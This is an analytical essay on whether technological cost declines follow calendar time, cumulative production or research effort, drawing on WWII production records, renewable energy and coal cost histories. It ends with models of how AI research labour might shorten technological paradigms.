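American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper, and arms output later levelled off and fell. Peacetime cost records generally lack this pattern. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used the wartime surge to estimate how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much came with time. They found that the two contributed roughly equally. The evidence that both mattered is fairly good, but the equal split is much less certain.

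### Orders that followed military need

In 1940, American officials considered twelve criteria, including price, when they placed military contracts. By March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed industrial mobilisation, used only three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories for the products that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

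Cost still had some influence on orders. The government renegotiated contracts once it knew what production had cost, so a firm gained little by filling an existing order more cheaply. But a plant that performed well could expect further orders, and when two aircraft could do the same job, the military may have preferred the cheaper one. Cost therefore probably affected total orders for a broad type of weapon less than it affected orders to individual plants.

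Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how unusual wartime production was. Ford started building it in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut output steeply by the spring of 1944. Output later recovered somewhat but never returned to its peak, while labour per vehicle fell more or less continuously throughout.

This counts against Goddard's formula, in which cost depends on current output. It doesn't favour experience over calendar time, since both kept increasing after the peak. Better evidence for experience is that labour per vehicle follows nearly a straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales. Ford built 3,773 of these vehicles in 26 months, or about 145 a month. The total multiplied several times over in the first few months, but near the end an average month added only about 4%. A straight line therefore means labour fell quickly at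 first and slowly later, as Wright's law predicts. But a new production line may improve fastest at the start for other reasons too, so data from one vehicle isn't enough to establish that experience was the cause.

The war weakened the correlation between time and experience but did not eliminate it. In the three sets of records that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with more than 0.9 in Lieberman's chemical industry data. Their abstract calls the correlation weak, but that understates the higher values. At 0.86, a steady time trend still accounts for about three quarters of the variation in experience.

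### The three sets of records

The labour records consist of 152 monthly series on the hours of work needed per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, five cover ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives and mostly cover motor vehicles.

The munitions records cover 523 products of all kinds but give each product's unit cost at only two dates, often August 1942 and August 1945. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives, and the team matched them to monthly production figures.

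The contract records are price indices for War Department branches from January 1942 to August 1945. The main estimate uses seven branches and excludes the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, and whose prices rose. Industry had already made such goods in large quantities before the war, which is a reason to treat them separately, but excluding the Corps also removed the branch that fitted the model worst.

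Cumulative production should include units made before the war, but the records rarely show how many there were. American firms built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the team credited each model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. The P-61 Black Widow fighter, with 680 built, therefore starts with a credit of 136 aircraft, and its experience doubles about 2.6 times during the war. If the count began with the first P-61, experience would double more than nine times, and each doubling would seem to save much less.

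### How much came from time and how much from experience

The main calculation divides each month's percentage fall in cost into two parts:

monthly fall in cost = m + w × monthly growth in experience

Here m is the fall that comes with time alone, as in Moore's law, and w is the exponent from Wright's law. The equation is Nordhaus's combination of the two laws, applied to monthly changes. It is more reliable for the wartime data than for peacetime records because experience grew so unevenly during the war.

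The working paper, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), gives the following estimates. The monthly figures are averages.

| Records | Fall in cost per month | Growth of experience per month | w | Saving per doubling of experience | m, per month | Time's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Munitions | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
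| Contracts | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Without the time trend, w would be 0.253 for the labour records, 0.098 for the munitions records and 0.189 for the contract records. Ignoring time would have nearly doubled the apparent effect of experience in two of the three cases. Adding current output to the calculation made very little difference, so economies of scale don't seem to explain the savings.

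The estimates are not equally reliable. Time and experience both have statistically significant effects in the labour and munitions records, but in the contract records neither effect is significant when the calculation includes both. The 54% figure is little more than a rough indication because it is based on only seven series.

The time trend in the labour records is also unlikely to measure general technological progress. A fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, far faster than productivity normally rises in an economy. Something else must have been improving in these plants, most of which made aircraft. New machinery, better management and research could each have contributed, and none of them depends on the passage of time alone.

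The published article agrees with the working paper, concluding that the two effects mattered "in roughly similar proportions", though some details may differ. The article's online appendix, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021), has a section on estimating prior experience for the labour records, which the working paper did not correct for prior experience. Changing the estimates of prior experience often shifted credit from experience to time, so the 33% may be somewhat low.

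### How stable the split is

The labour result depends heavily on the choice to analyse monthly changes, which puts time's share of the total fall at 33%. When Lafond and colleagues compared the levels of labour and experience instead, time contributed only about 0.4% a month, or 6% of the total fall. They prefer monthly changes, partly because the errors in the level estimates are closely related from one month to the next. This is a good reason, but the gap between the two results shows that time's share is not measured precisely. For the munitions records, a second method puts time's share at about a quarter instead of 60%, and neither time nor experience has a statistically significant effect.

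Other checks caused fewer problems. The results stayed similar when the team replaced the smooth time trend with a separate effect for each period, used the previous month's experience, or controlled for producer prices. Adding total war production, to test whether firms learned from one another, had no consistent effect. Allowing experience to fade over time somewhat increased the share attributed to time.

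The most damaging check replaced the common time trend with a separate one for each series. The effect of experience remained in the labour results but disappeared in the contract records. The uncertainty is so large that the original estimate could still be right, but the contract records are evidence that experience mattered only if one assumes that every branch had the same underlying trend.

The team also varied its estimates of prewar experience. Time's share never rose above about 70% unless they made assumptions they considered implausible. This limit accounts only for uncertainty about prior experience, and other problems could push the share higher. For instance, it is unclear whether the costs in the munitions handbook are adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 6% a year after 1942. If they aren't, real costs fell by about 1.3% a month instead of 0.8%, and time's share would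 be close to 70% even with the original estimates of prior experience.

The munitions and contract records largely cover the same purchases, so their similar shares are weaker confirmation than they appear. The estimates agreed only moderately when the team compared them branch by branch.

### Machines and the time trend

Several other studies suggest that machinery explains part of what these calculations attribute to experience or time. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected new data on investment in the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, and found that estimates of learning were sensitive to the amount of capital in the yards. A yard that buys more cranes and welding equipment needs less labour per ship, even if nobody has learned anything. Thompson also found that some of the measured gains came at the expense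 of quality.

The same problem could affect the labour records, which count hours of work but not the cost of machines. Labour per unit fell about eight times as fast as unit costs did in the other two sets. Aircraft production was improving rapidly, which probably explains much of the difference, but machines replacing workers may explain some of it.

Liberty ships also figure in the debate about whether experience fades. Mishina reports that an earlier study implied the shipyards kept only about 3% of their knowledge after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used better data and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. This makes it more reasonable to measure experience as a simple running total, at least for shipbuilding over a few years.

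*Decomposing Learning by Doing in New Plants* (Bahk and Gort, 1992), a peacetime study of 1,281 American factories that opened in 1973 or later, provides a possible explanation of the time trend. With labour, wages, capital and the plant's own experience held constant, output rose by about 2% a year. This trend disappeared when Bahk and Gort also accounted for the average age of the plant's equipment. Equipment that was one year newer on average went with roughly 3% more output. Doubling the plant's own experience still raised output, but by only about 3%, or 6% when they measured experience per worker.

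This suggests that progress elsewhere reaches a factory mainly through the machines it buys. If so, the gains attributed to time come from better equipment, and a factory that never replaced its machines would improve little over the years. This is a more specific version of the calendar view and resembles Arrow's theory, in which improvements are built into new equipment. But new equipment can't fully explain the wartime gains. Boeing's main plant had 96% of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1942, yet labour per B-17 kept falling until August 1944.

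### Plants under pressure

Mishina's study of Boeing's bomber plant casts doubt on both calendar time and cumulative production as measures of progress. The number of production workers stayed near 17,000 from early 1942. Many of the skilled men left for the armed forces or became supervisors, and inexperienced workers replaced them. The plant still built 362 bombers in March 1944, although Boeing had equipped it to build 75 a month.

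Mishina attributes this to better organisation. Parts fitted together with less rework, and managers divided the aircraft into more subassemblies so more people could work on it at once. The time an airframe spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to about two weeks in 1944.

He compared three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the plant's highest monthly output to date. The highest output explained the data best, and once he included it, cumulative output had no detectable effect. This fits Arrow's view that learning comes from solving new problems, except that here the problems come from record output rather than new machines.

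While output was growing, the highest output so far was almost the same as current output, so the test result depends largely on the last nine months, when Boeing was cutting production and converting the plant to a different bomber. That disruption could have raised labour per aircraft even if workers were still learning. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's result doesn't generalise to their data, and the M-20 is one case in which labour per unit kept falling after output peaked.

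Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) provides broader evidence that pressure matters. His data cover 204 combinations of plant and aircraft model, and his productivity measure accounts for capital as well as labour. He also found clear signs of reverse causation in ordinary learning-curve estimates, because the military sent orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly. Some of the experience effect in the labour records may therefore reflect good plants getting more work.

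To avoid this problem, Ilzetzki estimated demand from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If the air force needed more bombers, for example, orders rose at every bomber plant, whether or not it was improving. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. In plants already working close to capacity, productivity grew 60 to 100% faster in the following year than in plants with capacity to spare. The busy plants were more likely to adopt production-line methods, subcontracted more work and kept absenteeism down.

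This partly supports the production view, since more orders did make plants more productive. But it is hard to reconcile with a measure of a paradigm's age that counts every unit produced equally, because an order of the same size seems to have led to more improvement where managers could fill it only by finding a better way to work.

### Research and the end of a design

None of these studies can test the research view properly. Lafond and colleagues found no monthly research figures for individual products, although federal research grew very quickly during the war. Research that rose with a product's orders would be counted as an effect of experience, and research elsewhere in the economy would be counted as an effect of time. The split between experience and time therefore can't be used to estimate how much faster costs would have fallen with twice as many engineers.

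Mishina had better records for Boeing, and found little correlation between labour per airframe and the hours worked by design engineers and toolmakers. This is only slight evidence against the research view, because most of the more than 1,500 changes the engineers made to the B-17 after 1941 responded to requests from the battlefield, and few made the aircraft easier to build. Boeing's staff for planning and controlling production grew from 200 in 1939 to nearly 3,000 in 1945, although some of them worked on the next bomber. Whether their work counts as research is partly a matter of definition, but much of it was a deliberate effort to improve production.

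Most factories made fixed designs in very large numbers, and separate centres fitted the weapons, which changed more often. Solar panels and computer chips have improved through a long succession of designs, so the wartime estimates may not apply to them. The data also don't include the end of any paradigm. The longest labour series covers 64 months, and orders fell because the war was ending, not because engineers had run out of improvements.

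### What a mixed clock would imply

If calendar time and experience both have real effects, a technology's yearly rate of improvement is m + wg, where m is the part due to time and g is the yearly growth of experience. If m and wg are equal, doubling g raises the rate of improvement by half, because it doubles only wg. The rate would rise by 67% with the share from the labour records, and by 40% with the share from the munitions records.

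Suppose a technology's cost falls by 6% a year, with half of the decline coming from time and half from experience, which grows by 20% a year. At this pace, the technology's remaining headroom would last 20 years. The table shows how long the headroom would last under the mixed clock and under each law alone. All rates compound continuously.

| What happens to production | Moore's law | Mixed clock | Wright's law |
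|---|---|---|---|
| Experience keeps growing by 20% a year | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Experience grows by 40% a year instead | 20 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| Output stays at its present level | 20 years | 30 years | 268 years |

Under the mixed clock, a slump affects a paradigm much less than it does under Wright's law, because improvement never falls below 3% a year. Shortening a paradigm also takes a large increase in production. To reach the limit in 13 years instead of 20, the industry would have to multiply its cumulative output by about 200 instead of 55. Permanently doubling output, with the old growth rate afterwards, would bring the limit forward by less than two years.

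If time and experience contributed equally in wartime, time would usually contribute more in peacetime, because few industries sustain for long the 7.4% monthly growth in experience found in the munitions records. With the same m and w, time would account for about four fifths of the improvement in a product whose experience grew by 20% a year, instead of 60%. Doubling the growth of experience would then speed up progress by only about a fifth.

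## Whether paradigms end after a number of years or an amount of effort

Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law includes an end point, so forecasting how long a paradigm lasts also requires a limit or a successor. Given a limit, the three clocks (calendar time, cumulative production and research effort) give very different lifetimes. There is little evidence for testing these predictions, but it makes one simple version of the effort view unlikely, in which every paradigm takes the same amount of work to exhaust.

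### Lifetimes under each clock

Let H be the factor by which a paradigm can reduce cost before it reaches its limit. If cost follows one of the laws exactly until then, the paradigm's lifetime is ln(H) divided by the yearly rate of improvement. The table applies this to a paradigm with H = 10. In the formulas, m is the yearly fall in cost under Moore's law, w is the exponent in Wright's law, g is the yearly growth of cumulative production, r is the returns parameter and s is the yearly growth of research effort.

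| Clock | Lifetime | Example | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | ln H / m | Cost falls 5% a year | 46 |
| Cumulative production | ln H / (wg) | w = 0.3, production grows 5% a year | 154 |
| Cumulative production | ln H / (wg) | w = 0.3, production grows 30% a year | 26 |
| Research effort | ln H / (rs) | r = 0.5, research grows 5% a year | 92 |
| Research effort | ln H / (rs) | r = 0.5, research grows 10% a year | 46 |

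Under Wright's law, both industries in the table have to multiply their cumulative production by about 2,150 to reach the limit, but the faster one gets there 128 years sooner. If output stayed constant from the start, even the faster industry would need about 7,200 years. Under the calendar view, both would end at the same age if they had the same yearly rate.

In principle, one could distinguish between these views by collecting exhausted paradigms whose production or research grew at very different speeds and checking whether the faster-growing ones lasted fewer years.

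In the formulas, progress continues at full speed and then stops suddenly, but real technologies usually slow down first. Suppose cost starts at 100, can't go below 10, and the gap between them closes by 5% a year. Cost then reaches 15 after 58 years and 11 after 90 years, and never reaches 10. Measuring a paradigm's lifetime therefore requires deciding how close to the limit counts as the end, and in this example that choice can add more than thirty years.

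### S-curves plotted against effort

Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* makes the best-known argument for measuring a paradigm's exhaustion by effort rather than years. Foster argued that a technology's performance follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first because nobody understands the technology well. It speeds up once engineers know which problems are worth working on, and slows again near the technology's limits, where each further gain takes more effort than the last.

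Whether a technology looks mature can depend on whether its progress is plotted against time or effort. If a government cuts a research programme in half, a plot against time will flatten, and the technology will look mature even if it has plenty of room to improve. If funding grows quickly enough, a plot against time may not flatten until very late. A plot against effort avoids both mistakes, provided one has counted the effort correctly.

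Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, drew such plots for wind, geothermal and two kinds of solar power. They took American cost estimates for 1980 to 2005 and converted them into kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per dollar, so that better performance meant a higher number. On the horizontal axis they put cumulative research spending since 1974 by nine governments, including those of the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. For wind and geothermal power they then fitted a standard S-shaped formula:

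performance = P / (1 + a e^(−ki))

P is the limit, i is cumulative research spending, a sets the starting level and k sets how quickly spending brings results. Under this formula, going from 10% to 90% of the limit takes a fixed amount of money, whether governments spend it in five years or fifty. The coefficients that Schilling and Esmundo report put that amount at about $2.8 billion for wind and $8 billion for geothermal power. (They write the equation with natural logarithms, but their geothermal coefficients match the data only with logarithms to base 10, which these figures use.)

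On this view, a paradigm's lifetime depends only on effort. The fit was also very good, with an adjusted R² of 0.96 for wind and 0.95 for geothermal power. The estimated limit for wind was 50 kWh per dollar, which it would reach once governments had spent $6 billion. Geothermal power would reach its limit of 276 kWh per dollar after $16 billion.

The limits themselves are much less certain than the fit suggests. Schilling and Esmundo tried a range of values for P, and found that the wind data fitted better with lower limits and the geothermal data with higher ones. The data did not single out either limit. The mathematics explains why. When performance is far below P, the formula is almost the same as

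performance ≈ (P / a) e^(ki)

and only the ratio of P to a affects the curve. Doubling both leaves the early part unchanged but doubles the limit. A technology therefore reveals little about where it will stop until it has started to slow down. A limit of 276 kWh per dollar also means electricity at about a third of a cent per kWh, which should have seemed doubtful for a technology that involves drilling deep wells.

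### How the energy forecasts have fared

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, published by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in 2026, gives the average cost of electricity from new plants as $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind, $44 for solar panels, $89 for geothermal power and $115 for concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The conversions in the last column use the rise in American consumer prices between 2005 and 2025, which was roughly 65%. They are approximate because the 2005 figures are American estimates and the 2025 figures are world averages.

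| Technology | kWh per dollar, 2005 | Fitted limit | kWh per 2005 dollar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 20 | 50 | about 50 |
| Geothermal | 27 | 276 | about 19 |
| Solar panels | 4 | none given | about 38 |
| Concentrating solar | 8 | none given | about 14 |

Wind power has almost exactly reached its predicted limit. That is an impressive result for a forecast from 2009, but wind may still have room to improve. IRENA reports that its cost fell again in 2025, and if the cost keeps falling, the predicted limit was too low.

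Geothermal power has become more expensive, although its cost was forecast to fall. Its average cost depends on which few plants open in a given year, and IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports a 16% fall the year before the latest rise. Swings of that size are far too small to explain the forecast's error. Governments may have spent far less than $16 billion, and at their average pace up to 2005, spending that much would have taken about another ninety years. But low spending could explain slow progress but would not make costs rise. Developers may have used the best sites first, which would raise costs and offset some of the gains from research into turbines and drilling.

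Schilling and Esmundo placed solar panels at the very beginning of a slow curve, and concluded that governments had underfunded wind and geothermal research relative to solar. Panels have since improved about ninefold by this measure, far more than the other three technologies. Government research in nine countries was evidently a poor guide to the total effort behind solar panels. Schilling and Esmundo had no figures for industry research, and the nine countries did not include China or Germany, both of which later mattered greatly to solar power.

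The older cost data also allow a crude comparison between effort and time. Concentrating solar power became about 14% cheaper per year in the 1980s but only about 2.4% cheaper per year from 1990 to 2005, after governments had cut back research on it. A fixed yearly rate doesn't fit this slowdown. Progress that depends on research effort does fit it, but so does Wright's law, because builders completed hardly any new plants in the 1990s. Governments may also have cut the research because the technology looked unpromising, in which case the slowdown came before the cuts.

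### Limits that move and progress that comes in steps

Even a correct count of effort does little to help predict when a paradigm will be exhausted if the limit moves. The standard example is Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, which compared several manufacturers using the same technology. Schilling and Esmundo recount that IBM concluded in 1979 that drives using ferrite and oxide materials had reached their maximum data density, and switched to thin-film technology. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept using the old materials and eventually reached eight times the density that IBM had taken to be the limit.

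An error of that size matters as much as the choice of clock. The paradigm with room for a tenfold fall in cost at 5% a year would last 88 years instead of 46 if it had room for an eightyfold fall. It is also unclear whether Hitachi and Fujitsu found headroom that had always been there or created it by improving other parts of the drive. If engineers can create headroom, the amount of effort a paradigm can absorb isn't fixed when it begins, and part of the effort goes into raising the limit.

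Single S-curves may also be uncommon. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance typically stayed flat for years and then jumped, often several times. Sood, James and colleagues followed up in 2012 with a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which covered 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, computer monitors and car batteries. They withheld the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. A model with irregular steps and waits predicted those years better than the smooth curves, which included Moore's law and several S-curves.

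Irregular progress makes it hard to tell when a paradigm has ended. Suppose steps in a technology come four years apart on average, and a new step is equally likely at any moment. About 8% of the gaps between steps will then last longer than ten years, and the chance of at least one such gap among ten is 57%. An observer who declared a paradigm exhausted after a decade without a step would therefore often be wrong.

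This evidence is weaker against Foster than it first appears. Sood and colleagues plotted performance against time, but Foster's claim was about effort. They also recorded the best product on sale, which improves only when a firm releases a better one, so some of the steps come from the measure, and the underlying research could have advanced quite smoothly.

One of their findings slightly favours effort. When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them, as one would expect if a limited supply of researchers and money had to cover more alternatives. But they did not measure research directly, and crowded markets may differ in other ways.

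### Coal power after 1970

Coal-fired electricity has one of the few cost records long enough to show both a long decline and what followed. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the American record from 1882 to 2006. In 2006 dollars, the cost of generation fell from about 30 cents per kWh in 1902 to about 3 cents in 1970. It then rose 57% by 2006, although the industry kept building plants and burning coal.

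They divided the cost into its physical parts:

cost = operation and maintenance + fuel + capital

The fuel part is the delivered price of coal divided by its energy content and by the plant's thermal efficiency, the share of that energy which becomes electricity. The capital part is the yearly repayment on the construction cost divided by the plant's yearly electricity output. Separating these parts makes it possible to tell which improvement ran out.

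Improved efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall in cost up to 1970, more than any other factor. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about 33%. Another tenfold gain is physically impossible, since it would take efficiency above 100%. The steam cycle in a typical modern design has a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by almost a third. Running plants for more of the year contributed another 26% of the fall, and this is also limited because a plant can't run for more than the whole year.

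But the average efficiency of American plants stalled below what was technically possible. A few plants reached 40% in the 1960s, and the average in Europe and Japan kept rising after the American average had stopped. McNerney and colleagues suggest that utilities had found the best balance between the cost of fuel and that of a more elaborate plant. The limit was therefore partly economic, and it would have been higher if coal had been more expensive.

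The rise after 1970 had a different main cause, construction costs, which doubled between 1970 and 1987 and account for 87.5% of the overall increase. New laws required plants to have equipment that removes pollution, which made a coal plant a somewhat different product from the one that had been getting cheaper. Interest rates also rose and plants took longer to build, but researchers have not been able to explain the whole increase.

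Fuel also puts a floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity that better plant engineering cannot remove. The price of coal has risen and fallen for more than a century without a clear trend, as the prices of traded commodities tend to do. Fuel makes up a little under half of the cost of the electricity, so even if plants cost nothing to build and run, the electricity would still cost a little under half as much. Raising plant efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut the fuel cost by 23%.

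Coal is of limited use for choosing between calendar time, production and research effort. Cost rose after 1970 even as time passed and production accumulated, which contradicts both laws in their simple form. Utilities built few coal plants in the 1990s, and when McNerney and colleagues plot construction cost against cumulative capacity, the plants of the 2000s sit right next to those of the 1980s. Cost had changed little over many years in which the industry gained little experience, which mildly favours production. The record has no figures for research, so we can't tell whether efficiency stalled after a certain amount of research or because firms had stopped trying.

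Coal power also shows that a paradigm can last for decades after it stops improving. According to IRENA, renewable sources together overtook coal in worldwide installed capacity in 2025, about 55 years after American coal power had stopped getting cheaper. The date depended on progress in wind and solar power, so someone studying only coal plants could hardly have predicted it.

### When a successor arrives

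A successor becomes cheaper after a time that depends on its initial disadvantage and on how fast both technologies improve. If it starts out k times as expensive, and the yearly falls in cost are m₁ for the old paradigm and m₂ for the new one, then

years until the successor is cheaper = ln k / (m₂ − m₁)

Suppose the successor initially costs ten times as much as the old paradigm and becomes 8% cheaper each year. The old paradigm becomes 3% cheaper each year, and its cost can fall tenfold in total. The successor becomes the cheaper of the two after 46 years, even though the cost of the old paradigm could still fall further.

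If extra research doubles the old paradigm's rate to 6%, the paradigm exhausts its headroom after 38 years instead of 77, but the successor doesn't catch up until year 58. The old paradigm lasts twelve years longer, though it doesn't improve during the last nineteen. If the extra research instead doubles the successor's rate to 16%, the successor displaces the old paradigm after only 18 years. If both rates double, this takes 23 years.

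The same amount of effort can therefore lengthen or shorten a paradigm's life, depending on which technology people put it into. This is a serious problem for measuring a paradigm's lifespan as a fixed amount of effort, because its displacement depends mostly on effort put into another technology.

How people divide their effort also depends on how quickly the old paradigm is improving. Schilling and Esmundo note that a new technology often gives a worse return on effort at first, so established firms are reluctant to switch. Their engineers, suppliers and habits also suit the old design. Research on the successor may then stay small until the old technology starts improving more slowly, in which case the date of displacement would still be linked to the old technology's exhaustion. Jet engines are a partial exception, since engineers began developing them while propeller aircraft were still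 improving quickly.

### Whether new paradigms arrive at regular intervals

If each paradigm took a fixed amount of research, growing fields should go through paradigms faster and faster. Scott Alexander suggests that they generally don't. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay about artificial intelligence on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that later advances are harder to find but that fields also gain researchers, and that this usually keeps the time between advances "approximately constant".

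He offers this as an aside and gives no data for it, and his own list of AI landmarks doesn't show constant intervals. The list has multi-layer neural networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. This is only weak evidence against him, because the landmarks differ greatly in importance and people remember more of the recent ones. But it shows that the intervals depend heavily on what one counts as a paradigm.

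Even so, if the claim is roughly true and research effort keeps growing, each paradigm takes more effort than the last. Suppose effort grows by 7% a year and a new paradigm arrives every 20 years. Each 20-year period then contains about four times as much effort as the one before (e^(0.07 × 20) ≈ 4), and the fifth paradigm takes more than 250 times as much as the first. If every paradigm instead took the same effort as the first, the intervals would shrink from 20 years to about 8, 5, 4 and 3.

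Rising effort per paradigm doesn't contradict the research view, however. In the research equation, ideas get harder to find as technology improves, as they have in computer chips. Suppose each paradigm improves performance tenfold and the next starts at the level it reached. If crowding is negligible and the equation's exponent b is 0.6, each paradigm takes 10^0.6, or about four, times as much effort as the last. If research grows by 7% a year, each paradigm then lasts about twenty years.

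For a field that grows steadily, the calendar view and the research view therefore both predict regular intervals. If research growth fell to 3.5% a year, the intervals would eventually lengthen to forty years under the research view and stay at twenty under the calendar view. (A sudden jump in effort is a different matter, because a one-off increase doesn't keep compounding.)

This result depends on difficulty carrying over from one paradigm to the next. If a new approach instead brings its own easy early gains, as Foster's S-curves suggest, the effort per paradigm could rise more slowly or not at all. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

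Alexander's forecast for AI shows how much it can matter whether a paradigm's age is measured in years or effort. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the chance that a paradigm of age *a* survives another *t* years is a/(a + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of a comparable advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine, which matches his figures.

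This rule measures a paradigm's age in years, but one could equally measure it in research and expect the next paradigm once the field has done as much further research as it has since the last one. If research has grown by 7% a year since 2017 and keeps doing so, the expected wait falls from nine years to about five and a half. With growth of 30% a year, it falls to just over two. Alexander also thinks progress will be faster than the calendar version implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly, and he treats Astral Codex Ten's estimate as an upper bound. But the effort version doesn't account for research getting harder, and that could cancel much of the difference.

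### The missing record of lifetimes in effort

No published dataset appears to measure the lifetimes of many paradigms in research effort. Schilling and Esmundo come closest, but they cover a few technologies, count only some governments' spending, and include no paradigm that had clearly ended. Sood and colleagues cover far more technologies, often with decades of dates, but don't measure research effort. The coal record covers more than a century of costs, but not the amount of work that went into lowering them.

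Collecting the ages of paradigms would not be enough to fill the gap. If most paradigms turned out to last about forty years, that would fit the calendar view, but it would also fit the research view if research in most fields had grown at similar rates. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to compare paradigms with similar headroom and very different histories of research, and to estimate that headroom without using the date when progress stopped.

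Displacement would make such a dataset harder to interpret. When a successor replaces a paradigm that is still improving, as happened with the propeller, one learns only that exhausting it would have taken more effort than people had spent by then. Leaving such cases out would make paradigms look easier to exhaust than they are, because those with the most room to improve are the most likely to be replaced first. Counting them as exhausted would have a similar effect.

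It is therefore still unclear whether doubling the pace of research would bring a paradigm to its limit in half the time, slightly less time or the same time. Estimates have to take r or b from a period of steady progress in the middle of a paradigm's life and assume that the value stays constant up to the limit, although S-curves suggest that it would fall as the limit approaches.

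## How much AI research labour would shorten paradigms

If research effort determines how long a paradigm lasts, AI systems that suddenly multiply that effort would end the paradigm sooner. But the remaining time would usually shrink by a smaller factor than effort is multiplied by, because effort was already growing and researchers would have got through much of the remaining work quickly anyway. How much it shrinks depends on whether effort jumps once or keeps growing faster, and on how far researchers can get without more computing power or time for tests.

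### A single jump in effort

Let R be the work left in a paradigm, measured in years at today's pace of effective effort. Let g be the yearly growth of effective effort, compounded continuously (earlier, g stood for the growth of production). If effort jumps k-fold today and then grows as before, the work done after T years is k(e^(gT) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to R gives the paradigm's remaining life:

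T = (1/g) ln(1 + gR/k)

If a paradigm has 50 years of work left at today's pace and research effort grows by 10% a year, it will last another 17.9 years, by which time effort will have grown sixfold. An immediate tenfold jump in effort would cut the remaining life to 4.1 years, a reduction by a factor of 4.4.

Crowding among researchers weakens the effect. If effective effort grows only with the square root of their number, having ten times as many researchers multiplies effective effort by 3.2, and the paradigm lasts 9.5 years.

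Some steps also take the same time however many researchers there are. For example, the last improvement might need two years of testing that nobody can shorten.

| Jump in effective effort | Remaining life | With two years of testing at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 years | 19.9 years |
| 3.2-fold | 9.5 years | 11.5 years |
| 10-fold | 4.1 years | 6.1 years |

With the testing included, a tenfold jump in research shortens the paradigm's life by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4.4, and even unlimited research couldn't bring it below two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay, but not prevent, a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. That is right for a lag that occurs once, but if a paradigm has five generations of product left and each needs two years of testing before engineers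 can start on the next, it will last at least ten more years.

### Why one jump gives only a burst

If research effort grows at rate g, a k-fold jump raises it to the level it would otherwise have reached (ln k)/g years later. Effort then grows at the same rate as before, so the field's lead over its old trend can never exceed (ln k)/g years.

In the example, a tenfold jump can put progress at most 23 years ahead of the old trend. The first year after the jump brings as much progress as 7.2 years of the old trend, the second brings 4.5 years' worth, and the tenth brings 1.5. Progress then slows to nearly its old pace. For a 3.2-fold jump, the limit is 11.5 years.

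Faster growth in effort, by contrast, makes little difference at first and a great deal later. The table compares a tenfold jump in effort with a permanent rise in its growth rate from 10% to 40% a year.

| Work left, in years at today's pace | Old trend | Tenfold jump | Growth of 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.9 years | 4.1 years | 7.6 years |
| 500 | 39.3 years | 17.9 years | 13.3 years |
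| 5,000 | 62.2 years | 39.3 years | 19.0 years |

How much AI would shorten a paradigm depends on whether it would raise research effort once, when it first replaced human researchers, or keep raising it faster and faster. A one-time jump shortens a paradigm more than faster growth does if little work is left, and less if a lot is left.

### The threshold for lasting acceleration

Research effort could keep growing faster if AI researchers improved the software they run on. When that software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then improve it further. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

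The research equation shows which effect is stronger. In that equation, the yearly rate of progress is proportional to S^L A^(−b), where S is research input, A is efficiency, L allows for crowding and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI software does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, S is proportional to A, and

yearly rate ∝ A^(L − b)

The returns parameter r is L/b. As the software improves, progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

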